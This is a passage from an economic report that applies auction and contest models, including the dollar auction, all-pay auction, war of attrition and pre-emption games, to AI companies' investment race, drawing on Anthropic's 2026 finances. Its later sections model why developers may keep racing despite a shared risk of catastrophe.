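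Later economists kept O'Neill's assumption that budgets are known and still found escalation. According to Waniek and colleagues, Wolfgang Leininger showed in 1989 that the game also has equilibria in which players choose at random and escalate. O'Neill's rule against bidding when indifferent matters here because players who randomise must be indifferent. Gabrielle Demange showed in 1992 that if the players are somewhat uncertain about each other's strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation. Ødegaard and Zheng describe the escalation in her model as moderate.

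Waniek and colleagues add spite as another cause. They study a bidder who cares partly about the rival's losses, facing an opponent who assumes the bidder is ordinary and plays O'Neill's strategy. With equal budgets, a strongly spiteful bidder can almost always make the opponent spend most of its budget, and still wins the prize. A bidder who cares only about hurting the opponent can do more damage with a smaller budget than with a larger one, perhaps because the opponent expects to beat a weak rival easily.

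### The all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and every bidder pays what they bid. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) mentions lobbying, research races, political campaigns and contests for promotion among the applications of such auctions. The difficulty for each bidder is deciding how much to commit without being able to see or respond to a rival's bid.

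Suppose two bidders each value the prize at V. Neither can use a fixed bid in equilibrium, because the other would bid slightly more, so both must randomise their bids. A bidder will only randomise among bids that do equally well on average.

That condition is enough to find the equilibrium. Let F(x) be the probability that Ben bids less than x. If Ann bids x, she wins with probability F(x) and pays x either way, so her expected payoff is

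V·F(x) − x.

Ann's expected payoff has to be the same for every bid she might make. A bid close to zero costs almost nothing and almost never wins, so that payoff is zero. So F(x) = x/V, meaning Ben's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and V. By the same argument, so is Ann's.

With V at 100, a bid of 30 wins 30% of the time and a bid of 80 wins 80% of the time, so both break even on average. Each player bids 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize. Economists call the share of a prize's value that contestants spend competing for it *rent dissipation*, and here it averages 100%. No bid exceeds 100, but in half of all auctions the two bids add up to more than the prize is worth.

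Baye and colleagues prove that when all bidders value the prize at V, their expected bids sum to V in every equilibrium, however many bidders there are. Three bidders using the same strategy each bid a third of V on average. With three or more bidders, there is also a continuum of equilibria in which bidders use different strategies. In one three-bidder equilibrium, the third bidder stays out half the time and otherwise bids more than a quarter of V.

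Inequality between the bidders does reduce the total. Suppose that the prize is worth 100 to Ann and only 60 to Ben. Ben will never bid more than 60, so Ann can guarantee herself a profit of 40 by bidding 60, or a hair above it. Her expected payoff in equilibrium is exactly that 40, whatever she bids in her range. If G(x) is the probability that Ben bids no more than x, then

100·G(x) − x = 40, so G(x) = (40 + x)/100.

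At x = 0 this gives 40%, the probability that Ben bids nothing. Otherwise he bids uniformly between 0 and 60. Ben's expected payoff is zero, so Ann's bids must satisfy 60·F(x) − x = 0, which means she always bids uniformly between 0 and 60.

| | Ann (prize worth 100) | Ben (prize worth 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | never | 40% of the time |
| Average bid | 30 | 18 |
| Chance of winning | 70% | 30% |
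| Expected payoff | 40 | 0 |

Together they spend 48, which is less than the prize is worth to either. Ben spends less because he is often outmatched, and Ann because she never has to bid more than 60. If the prize were worth 300 to Ann and still 60 to Ben, he would stay out 80% of the time and their total would drop to 36. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses unequal valuations to explain why few groups lobby actively for a political favour and why they spend so little relative to its value.

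The players can also differ in ability. Baye and colleagues point out that a bidder who needs more money to produce the same effort behaves like one who values the prize less. If Ann and Ben want the prize equally but Ben's costs are two-thirds higher than Ann's, the table's numbers for staying out and for winning still hold.

Splitting a race into stages can also lower spending. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) analyses contests in which players fight a series of battles and the prize goes to whoever wins enough of them. Expected total effort is less than the prize in all but trivial cases, and its upper bound depends on the shortest possible route to victory. The shortfall is partly due to a discouragement effect, in which a player who has lost early battles has less reason to try hard in later ones. In a tug-of-war, where a player has to get a fixed number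 of battles ahead to win, total effort does not approach the full prize even when that number is very large.

### The war of attrition

The war of attrition comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, asked how two animals settle a dispute by display, without fighting. The animal that continues longer wins. The display ends when the other leaves, so both lose the same amount of time and energy.

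Suppose that two companies compete for a market worth 100 that only one of them can hold, and that each pays 10 a month to stay in. Ann is deciding whether to leave now or stay for another short period, dt. Staying costs her 10·dt. If Ben leaves at a rate of h a month, she has a chance of h·dt of winning 100 in that period. She is indifferent when

100·h·dt = 10·dt,

so h is 0.1, or 10% a month. If Ben were likelier than that to leave, Ann would certainly stay, and if he were less likely, she would leave at once. In the symmetric equilibrium both therefore leave at a rate of 10% a month, however long the contest has already lasted.

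The contest ends as soon as either side leaves. Their combined rate of leaving is 20% a month, so the contest lasts five months on average. Together they spend 20 a month, or 100 over an average contest, which is as much as the prize is worth. Each has an even chance of winning and pays 50 on average, so each side's expected profit is zero.

The University of Helsinki lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) derive the same rule from costs. If R is the value of the prize, the probability that a contestant gives up before paying c is 1 − e^(−c/R). On average, a contestant is prepared to pay the full value of the prize, which here means staying for ten months. It pays only half of that on average because the contest ends when the less patient side leaves.

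Maynard Smith also showed that this rule is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, meaning that if a whole population follows it, a rare mutant with another strategy can't spread. Tim Bishop and Chris Cannings extended his model to more general payoffs in 1978. According to *A dynamic programming approach to evolutionarily stable strategy theory* (2016), they found that under certain conditions the extended model still has a single stable strategy, in which contestants choose how long to stay at random from a specified distribution.

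Bishop and Cannings also considered contests with a maximum length. Suppose that the contest between the two companies has to end after twelve months, and that a coin toss decides it if both are still in. With less than five months to go, staying to the end costs a company under 50 and gives it an even chance of winning 100, so neither leaves. Both quit at the usual rate until month seven, and any company still in at that point stays until the deadline. A known time limit therefore does not settle the contest early, although a known budget does settle O'Neill's auction early. The opening bidder in that auction can jump straight to 12 units, whereas neither company can move through the months faster than the other.

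Contestants in a war of attrition also have little to gain by revealing their plans. Maynard Smith argued that if an announcement alone could settle the contest, everyone would announce that they would go on forever. An accurate announcement does not help either, because an opponent who learns that its rival will leave soon simply waits. He therefore expected animals to display at a constant intensity until they give up. Research on Siamese fighting fish agreed fairly well with this prediction, with no consistent difference between eventual winners and losers until close to the end.

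Contestants can avoid the waste if they can recognize a difference between them, such as who arrived first. Suppose both follow the rule "whoever arrived first stays, and whoever arrived second leaves at once". The second arrival has no reason to break the rule, because the first is prepared to spend more than the prize is worth. This works even if arriving first gives no advantage in a long contest. In an experiment Maynard Smith cites, a male baboon who had watched another male form a bond with a female did not challenge him. When the experimenter reversed the two males' roles with a second female, the male who now watched did not challenge either.

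Real contestants may decide when to leave for private reasons, such as how hungry they are or how much money they have left, that only look like chance to everyone else. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) show that with such private information, the war of attrition has a continuum of unequal equilibria. A visible difference between the sides can make one far more persistent than the other, even if it doesn't affect what either stands to gain.

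When the prizes are unequal, the company with less to gain can be more likely to win. Suppose again that winning is worth 100 to Ann and 60 to Ben, and that each pays 10 a month. To keep Ann indifferent between staying and quitting, Ben has to quit at a rate of 10% a month. To keep Ben indifferent, Ann has to quit at a rate of 10/60, or about 17% a month. If both are in the contest from the start, Ben wins 62.5% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but it's hard to believe that real companies behave this way. An equilibrium in which the weaker side leaves at once and neither side pays anything seems more realistic.

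### When bidders stop

Amann and Leininger (1996) treat the all-pay auction and the war of attrition as members of one family that differ in what the winner pays. The winner pays its own bid in an all-pay auction and the loser's bid in a war of attrition. The dollar auction is closely related and adds open bidding in steps. The table compares the three models for two equal bidders and a prize of 100, with steps of 5 in the dollar auction.

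| | Dollar auction, once both have bid | All-pay auction | War of attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total spending | 105 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that total spending exceeds the prize | 39% | 50% | 37% |
| Chance that the winner alone pays more than the prize | 14% | none | 14% |

In the dollar auction and the war of attrition, a bidder's chance of stopping does not change as its losses grow. A bidder that has lost twice the value of the prize is exactly as likely to continue as one that has just started. Spending eventually ends because one side happens to quit, not because continuing has become too expensive. The all-pay auction does have a limit, since no sensible bidder commits more than V, but the bidders have to choose before they learn anything about each other. In O'Neill's version of the dollar auction, the second bidder stops without spending anything.

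Higher costs make bidders quit sooner but do not save them money. If staying in the war of attrition costs 20 a month instead of 10, each side quits at a rate of 20% a month and the contest lasts two and a half months on average, but the two sides still spend 100 in total. A more valuable prize makes them stay longer and spend more. If the prize is worth 200 instead of 100 and staying costs 10 a month, each side quits at a rate of only 5% a month, the contest lasts ten months on average and total spending doubles.

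### Pre-emption games

Unlike a war of attrition, in which each player hopes the other will leave first, a *pre-emption game* gives an advantage to the first player to move. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published the standard analysis in 1985, for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) explains that players move earlier than is best for them because they fear a rival will move first, until being first is worth no more than being second.

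Suppose that two companies, Ann's and Ben's, are developing the same product. Whichever launches first earns 10 for every month it has spent on development, up to 100 for a finished product in month ten. The other launches later and earns 40. Without a rival, either would wait until month ten. But if Ann plans to launch then, Ben can launch just before her and earn nearly 100 instead of 40, so Ann has to launch even earlier. This continues back to month four, when launching first earns 40, the same as launching second. Together they earn 80, instead of the 140 they would have earned if both had waited. Neither has spent more than it planned to, and the loss comes entirely from selling an unfinished product.

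Waste comes from staying too long in a war of attrition and from moving too soon in a pre-emption game. Binding promises also work differently in the two games. In the pre-emption game, if Ben could bind himself not to launch before month ten, Ann could safely finish her product. In a war of attrition, if he bound himself to leave after six months, Ann would stay for all six, because she would pay 60 for a prize of 100.

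It is often unclear which game a company is in, because in many real markets nobody can tell in advance whether moving first or second is better (*Quick or Persistent?*). Some contests combine the two games. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) analyses one in which a player who is still waiting can earn more once its rival has moved, but is penalised for moving last. Each player therefore has a reason to let the other go first, but not to follow too late.

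## How well these auctions describe AI spending

AI developers pay before they know who will win, as bidders do in all three auctions. The auction models also rest on assumptions about the prize, the losers, and what bidders can see and afford. AI development fits some of these assumptions much better than others. Much of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its finances before listing its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026.

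### Is there a single prize?

In the standard models, one winner takes everything. AI would come closest to this if one developer automated AI research first and then pulled away from the rest. Anthropic takes the possibility seriously. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that its core plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri also model the race as winner-takes-all, with the prize being artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities.

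So far, though, several developers have shared the market. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion annualised, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In October, OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

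Developers of cheaper models can also earn money, although the best models earn a disproportionate share. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* gives the example of Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to different models. Open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of the text on Vercel in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

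The lead also changes often among the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to TechCentral.ie. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% that quarter. By late October, Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next release.

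Competition among AI developers looks like a series of short contests, each for a few months of strong sales. But the series could still end in a winner-take-all contest if automated research eventually gives one developer a lasting lead. In that case, revenue from current sales partly serves to keep developers in the competition until then.

### What the losers recover

Unlike the second-highest bidder in a dollar auction, who loses the whole bid, an AI developer that comes second has earned money from selling models all along. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, so its sales roughly covered its running costs. According to figures that Mowshowitz quotes from the prospectus, it had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments,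 so it had used up little of their money.

Revenue earned during the race makes it less ruinous, but can also make it longer. In the war of attrition described above, two companies each pay 10 a month for a chance at a prize of 100, and each leaves at a rate of 10% a month. Suppose each also earns 8 a month from customers while it stays. Its net cost is now 2 a month, so its equilibrium rate of leaving falls to 2% a month, and the contest lasts 25 months on average instead of five. On average, the companies now spend 500 between them instead of 100, but customers cover 400 of that, so their combined net cost is still 100. If revenue covered the whole cost, neither company would have any reason to leave.

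A developer that falls behind can also rent its chips to a rival, which in auction terms means selling part of its bid to another bidder. SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes the Grok models, competes with Anthropic and also supplies it with computing capacity. Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

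How much a losing developer can recover by selling its chips depends on why it lost. If a rival has a better model, that rival probably needs more chips and will pay for them. If AI as a whole earns less than developers expected, they will all have spare chips at the same time.

Chips also age quickly. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an investor's essay from earlier in the boom, reports industry experts' view that nobody will train a frontier model in the same data centre twice, because by the time the first model is ready, the chips are out of date and rivals have built larger clusters. Chips that are outdated for training still have value, though, because they can run models for customers.

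### Visible bids

In a dollar auction, each bidder sees the other's bid and can respond to it. AI developers can do the same with infrastructure spending. Anthropic's prospectus lists its cloud contracts, including $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, all payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Sequoia Capital describes the cloud companies as bidding this way, with each expansion by Microsoft giving Amazon a reason to expand, and vice versa. Land, electricity and labour are scarce, so a company that waits may lose them to a rival.

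But even published totals are hard to interpret. By 30 September, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. TechCentral.ie counts at least $417 billion as locked in since late 2025 and says cancellable or planned contracts could nearly double that total. A rival that treated the largest figure as Anthropic's bid could easily overreact.

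Research is much harder to observe. Rivals cannot see how Anthropic divides its chips between training and serving customers, or what its unreleased models can do. They choose their research budgets largely without that information, as bidders do in a sealed all-pay auction.

### Budgets that grow with the bidding

O'Neill's solution to the dollar auction works backwards from the largest bid that either player can afford. AI developers have no such fixed limit, because they can raise more money during the race. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing and another $26 billion by selling shares privately to other companies. In June, Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

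Companies are also borrowing more. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift from paying for AI investment out of cash flow to paying for it with debt, and *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) also describes the surge in AI investment as increasingly debt-financed. Amodei has said he would like Anthropic to use debt at some point, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

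Some of the money comes from companies that stand to gain from further bidding. The buyers in Anthropic's private sale included the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, along with Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic and also develop their own models. In the auction, this would be like Ben lending Ann the money for her next bid and earning a commission on it.

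Investors do set some limit. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, The Paypers reports, but lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. A sharp fall in technology shares on 5 November brought the range down to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. Anthropic then sold its shares above the price range it first set. Rivals have no firm point from which to reason backwards when the limit moves this much within six weeks.

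### A prize that changes in value

The dollar bill in a dollar auction has a fixed value, but the value of leading in AI can change as developers spend. Larger training runs can produce models that do work earlier models couldn't, while extra capacity and competition push prices down. According to TechCentral.ie, the investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, says total spending on AI would hold up even after a 90% price cut if usage keeps growing at its present pace. That growth is far from certain, but so far the market has grown despite falling prices.

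Heavy spending on AI doesn't prove that the prize is enormous. The Windfall Trust, in *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, works out what the largest AI investors would have to believe for their spending to make sense. Its most optimistic extrapolation implies a 170% boost to productivity. But the Trust acknowledges that this figure is too high if companies are overbuilding or investing early to pre-empt rivals. The auction models show how companies could do so without misjudging the prize.

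### The Bank for International Settlements model

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, applies contest theory directly to the AI boom. It models a winner-take-most contest, in which firms compete for a few dominant positions that bring in most of the revenue. Firms can gain a head start by committing capital early, and they can fund this with debt or *circular* financing. In a circular deal, for example, a chip supplier buys a stake in a developer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's chips.

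The central idea is a *contest externality*, a cost that one firm's investment imposes on its rivals by taking revenue from them. In an invented example, two companies each own one data centre, which costs 24. The industry earns 100, which they share in proportion to capacity, so each receives 50 and makes a profit of 26.

If one company builds a second data centre, industry revenue rises to 120. The new data centre costs 24 and adds only 20, so the industry as a whole loses 4. But the company that built it now has two-thirds of the capacity and receives 80, which is 30 more than before. Ten of those 30 come from its rival, whose revenue falls to 40.

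The rival can respond by building a second data centre. If industry revenue then reaches 130, each company receives 65. The rival gains 25 in revenue for a cost of 24, so building is worthwhile. Both companies now make a profit of 17, down from 26, and neither can do better by going back to one data centre while the other keeps two. They have invested twice as much as would have been best for the industry, even though neither miscalculated.

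*The AI investment race* uses company accounts and disclosed deals to estimate that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, the level that the technology's returns to society would justify. The estimate rises to about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices bring in fewer extra sales. New capacity then adds less to the industry's revenue, so more of a builder's gain has to come from its rivals. Khan's view of the market, if it is right, suggests that demand is more elastic and the estimate should be nearer the lower figure. However, usage could be growing for reasons other than price, and nobody can observe the efficient level directly. I would put more weight on the finding that investment is above the efficient level than on either number.

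The direction at least agrees with a thought experiment in Sequoia Capital's essay, which argues that a company with no rivals would build slowly, no matter how transformative it expected AI to be.

The auctions end when a bidder gives up, but the boom in the BIS model ends when revenue disappoints, even if no firm has decided to stop. Indebted firms then have to sell their data centres and chips at fire-sale prices, because the hardware is specialised and its natural buyers are other AI companies, many of which are also short of money. The losses grow with debt, and one firm's failure can spread to its suppliers and investors. A larger boom leads to a deeper bust, and the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely. The boom can continue only if the technology is very productive.

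The BIS gave a similar warning in its annual report. According to Fortune (2026), the BIS is concerned that the largest cloud companies are all making the same bet at once because they expect only a handful to dominate. American Banker adds that in the BIS's modelling, the industry's total payoff after investment costs could turn negative. Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust* mentions two earlier booms of this kind, the American canal mania of the 1830s and the British railway mania of the 1840s.

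The working paper *The AI investment race* is about financial stability, and its published summary does not mention safety. None of the works in its reference list, as given by the economics index IDEAS, appear to be about AI safety either. If extra investment also raises the chance of serious harm to outsiders, the efficient level is lower than a purely economic estimate and the over-investment is larger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes such harm in a race model. Still, building too many data centres is a different problem from taking too little care. A developer can use spare chips to serve existing models or run safety tests, but a bust could leave it with less money for safeguards.

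### Investors and contracts as reasons to continue

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus, quoted by TechCentral.ie, that its safety precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals without similar restraints. It also says that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). David Hsu of the Wharton business school argues in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety". Companies routinely list everything that might go wrong in these documents, so the warning does not reveal how much Anthropic expects to lose by taking precautions.

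Ordinary shareholders cannot order Anthropic to go faster. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the founders' company has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and that a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. Shareholders can still sell their shares, or decline to buy more when the company next needs money. Valuations of Anthropic fell after its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 47%, though the later fall in the wider market makes it hard to isolate the effect of the slower growth.

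Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A few weeks later, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced its pretraining delay. Either the company was more willing to slow down than the filing suggested, or it found slowing down easier once it had the money.

Long contracts may create more pressure than shareholders' votes. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon runs to April 2036. Customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains. About $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

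These contracts also change the cost of a pause. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would owe SpaceXAI more than $4 billion over a six-week delay whether or not it trained a model. Like sunk costs, these unavoidable payments should not affect the decision to pause, but they mean that a pause saves very little money to offset the revenue it delays. Anthropic can reduce the loss by using the idle chips to serve customers. It also had enough cash at the end of September to cover nearly two years of payments at the coming year's rate, so it did not need to release any particular model to pay its next bill.

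Delaying a new model by six months could lose a developer a lot of revenue. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The loss from a delay would be smaller than this suggests, because many customers who move to a new Claude model would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. It would depend mainly on how many customers left for a rival.

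### Which model fits which decision

AI spending resembles an auction in that returns are concentrated, developers commit money years ahead, and a developer that falls behind may find it harder to raise more. It differs in that developers earn revenue during the race, they can reuse or rent out their chips, and several may well survive and make a profit. How much each of these points matters depends on the spending decision.

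| Decision | Closest model | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power to order for the coming years | All-pay auction | Several developers can earn a return, and spare chips have other uses. |
| Whether to answer a rival's new data centre | Dollar auction | The company that comes second keeps a working data centre. |
| Whether to stay at the frontier for another year | War of attrition | Revenue covers much of the cost of staying. |
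| When to release a finished model | Pre-emption game | The lead lasts only months, so being second costs less than the whole market. |

The auction models explain how much developers invest better than they explain what a developer does when an AI system reaches a safety threshold. By then the developer has paid most of the system's cost, but it still has to decide when to release the system and whether to train a successor. The pre-emption game describes the release decision better, and the decision to train a successor is closer to the war of attrition.

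The pre-emption game implies that a developer will wait longer when no rival is close. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos from February to June 2026 fits this, since by Amodei's account the company had a lead of several months. A developer whose rival is about to release a similar model has a stronger reason to cut its testing short, even if both companies have plenty of cash and neither is worried about recovering what it has spent.

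## Why a developer may continue in a race it expects to do harm

The auction models leave out the harm that safety thresholds exist to prevent. A bidder in those auctions can lose only its own money, and can avoid any loss by not bidding. If one developer's AI system caused a catastrophe, its rivals would suffer too, including any that had stopped. A developer therefore can't protect itself by leaving the race, and staying in may be rational even if the developer expects the race to leave everyone worse off.

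### A race with a shared catastrophe

In an example with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, have each reached a safety threshold and must decide whether to continue. Winning the race is worth 100. Finishing costs a developer another 20, on top of earlier spending that it can't recover. If both continue, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one continues, it is certain to win. The probability of a catastrophe is 8% if both continue, 6% if only one does and zero if both stop. If a catastrophe happens, each developer loses L, whoever caused it.

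A's expected payoff is its expected profit minus its expected loss from a catastrophe:

- If both continue, A gets 50 − 20 − 0.08L, or 30 − 0.08L.
- If A continues alone, it gets 80 − 0.06L.
- If A stops alone, it gets −0.06L.
- If both stop, A gets 0.

When L is 500, a catastrophe is five times as bad for a developer as winning is good. The payoffs are then as follows, with A's first.

| | B stops | B continues |
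|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −30, 50 |
| **A continues** | 50, −30 | −10, −10 |

If B stops, A gains 50 by continuing and nothing by stopping. If B continues, A loses 10 by continuing and 30 by stopping. A does better to continue in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore continue, and each expects to lose 10, although neither would have lost anything if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one at the start of this report, except that both players now expect to lose by racing.

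Dropping out would save A the remaining 20 in costs. It would also lower the risk by two percentage points, which would reduce expected damage by 10. But A would give up an even chance at the prize, and that chance is worth 50.

### How the size of the loss changes the game

A larger L eventually makes stopping worthwhile, but the point at which this happens depends on what the other developer does. Both developers prefer racing to a joint stop as long as 30 − 0.08L is above zero, which means L is below 375. If B stops, A should continue as long as 80 − 0.06L is above zero, or L is below about 1,333. If B continues, A should continue as long as

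30 − 0.08L > −0.06L,

which means L is below 1,500.

| Loss to each developer (L) | A's best reply if B stops | A's best reply if B continues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 375 | Continue | Continue | Both race, and both prefer this to a joint stop |
| 375 to 1,333 | Continue | Continue | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1,333 to 1,500 | Stop | Continue | Assurance game |
| Above 1,500 | Stop | Stop | Both stop |

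When L is between 1,333 and 1,500, A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to stop. If L is 1,400, A should stop if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that B will stop. If L is 1,350, A should stop only if it thinks that chance is more than three-quarters. If L is below 1,333, A would do better to continue even if it knew that B would stop.

A's decision also depends on its remaining cost. If its rival continues, each reduction of 10 in that cost adds 500 to the loss at which A would stop. A developer that has already paid for its chips and training run saves little by stopping.

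*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar sequence for two states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and measures the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. When the harm is small, both states race. When it is larger, they would both pause if they trusted each other, and when it is largest, both pause regardless. If one state is far ahead, it can also happen that the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because the leader's caution gives it a chance. The symmetrical example doesn't have this outcome.

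Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable pause are currently limited but improving, because open letters and opinion polls suggest that people now expect greater harm from losing control than they did before. RAND, an American research organisation, also built a formal model of the race, which suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. Expressions of concern are weak evidence of what developers will do. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they have continued to develop AI.

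L is hard to estimate for a real developer. If a company counted only its shareholders' money, its L could hardly be much larger than the company's own value. If that were close to 100, the developers would be in the top row of the table and would want to race. L could be much larger only if the people in charge gave weight to their own lives or other people's. Some of them talk as if they do. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

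*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects the usual label for the race. In the example, that label fits only some values of L. Even in the top row, where both developers are content to race, the result may be bad for everyone else. At an L of 300, each developer expects to gain 6, while people outside the two companies face an 8% risk of catastrophe and have no say.

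### Total risk and marginal risk

Safety thresholds usually concern what a developer's own model can do, regardless of its rivals' models. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first frameworks were meant to treat training past a threshold without the matching protections as unsafe. In the example, a developer following such a rule would consider the total risk of 8% and stop once 0.08L exceeded its expected profit of 30, which happens when L is above 375.

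But if B is going to continue, A's choice depends only on its marginal risk, the two percentage points it adds by continuing too. The expected damage from those two points exceeds 30 only if L is above 1,500. For any loss between 375 and 1,500, A can consistently believe both that the race isn't worth the risk and that leaving would be a mistake.

Anthropic similarly separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers don't.

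The marginal risk can even be zero. Suppose the risk is 8% whether one developer continues or both do, perhaps because both would build much the same system and one is enough to cause the catastrophe. If B continues, A now gets 30 − 0.08L by continuing and −0.08L by stopping. The expected loss is the same either way, so A should continue no matter how large L is.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect". In Tan's model, whoever deploys AGI first pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D. When the second player gets no share of the prize, deploying first is better than coming second if

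πV − (1 − π)D − I > −(1 − π)D.

The terms with D cancel, leaving V > I/π. If the cost (I) is 20 and the chance of safety (π) is 92%, a player will deploy for a prize (V) of about 22.

For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, the prize would also have to cover the expected damage, so it would need to be worth at least 65 if D is 500, or 109 if D is 1,000. Tan calls the gap between the two limits the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens this gap without deterring anyone. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a more destructive war gives a state a stronger reason not to strike first, because a state that holds back can expect its rival to do the same.

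Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. In the version of the example with a constant 8% risk, A should still stop if B stops and L is above 1,000. The developers could then settle on both stopping, but they could also settle on both racing, however large the loss. Tan accepts that mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in a 2025 model, but argues that it is too late for restraint once the race is under way. That distinction is less clear for companies that decide every few months whether to train another model.

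How the two developers' risks combine also matters. If each independently added 4 points, A would stop once L passed 750 if its rival continued, but only once L reached 2,000 if its rival stopped. Between those values, each developer would want to continue only if the other stopped, so one of them would probably race alone.

### The argument about less careful rivals

Anthropic argues that a careful developer's marginal risk may be negative. It says that if such a developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". In the example, suppose the risk is 9% if B continues alone but 8% if both continue, because A's presence makes the industry more careful. Continuing then leaves A better off by 30 + 0.01L, an advantage that grows with the severity of the catastrophe.

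Tan finds the same effect and calls it a "saviour premium". A developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, equal to the harm a catastrophe would do multiplied by the difference in safety. The people who worry most about catastrophe may therefore be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

Small errors in the estimated risk can reverse the conclusion. If the risk is 8% when both continue and 6% when only B does, A should stop if L exceeds 1,500. If the risk with only B continuing is 7%, the threshold rises to 3,000, and if it is 8% or more, A should never stop. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe this precisely, so the argument has to rest on four premises: rivals will not slow down, the developer is safer than they are, leading lets it improve safety, and its progress does not speed up the others.

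Several people who run AI companies seem to accept that rivals will not slow down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Each developer that joins for this reason gives the others more reason to believe the same. But rivals might slow down if one developer did. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to more caution makes its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that some firms may hold back from deployment to learn from their rivals' experience. Chinese developers would also have less to copy if American ones slowed down.

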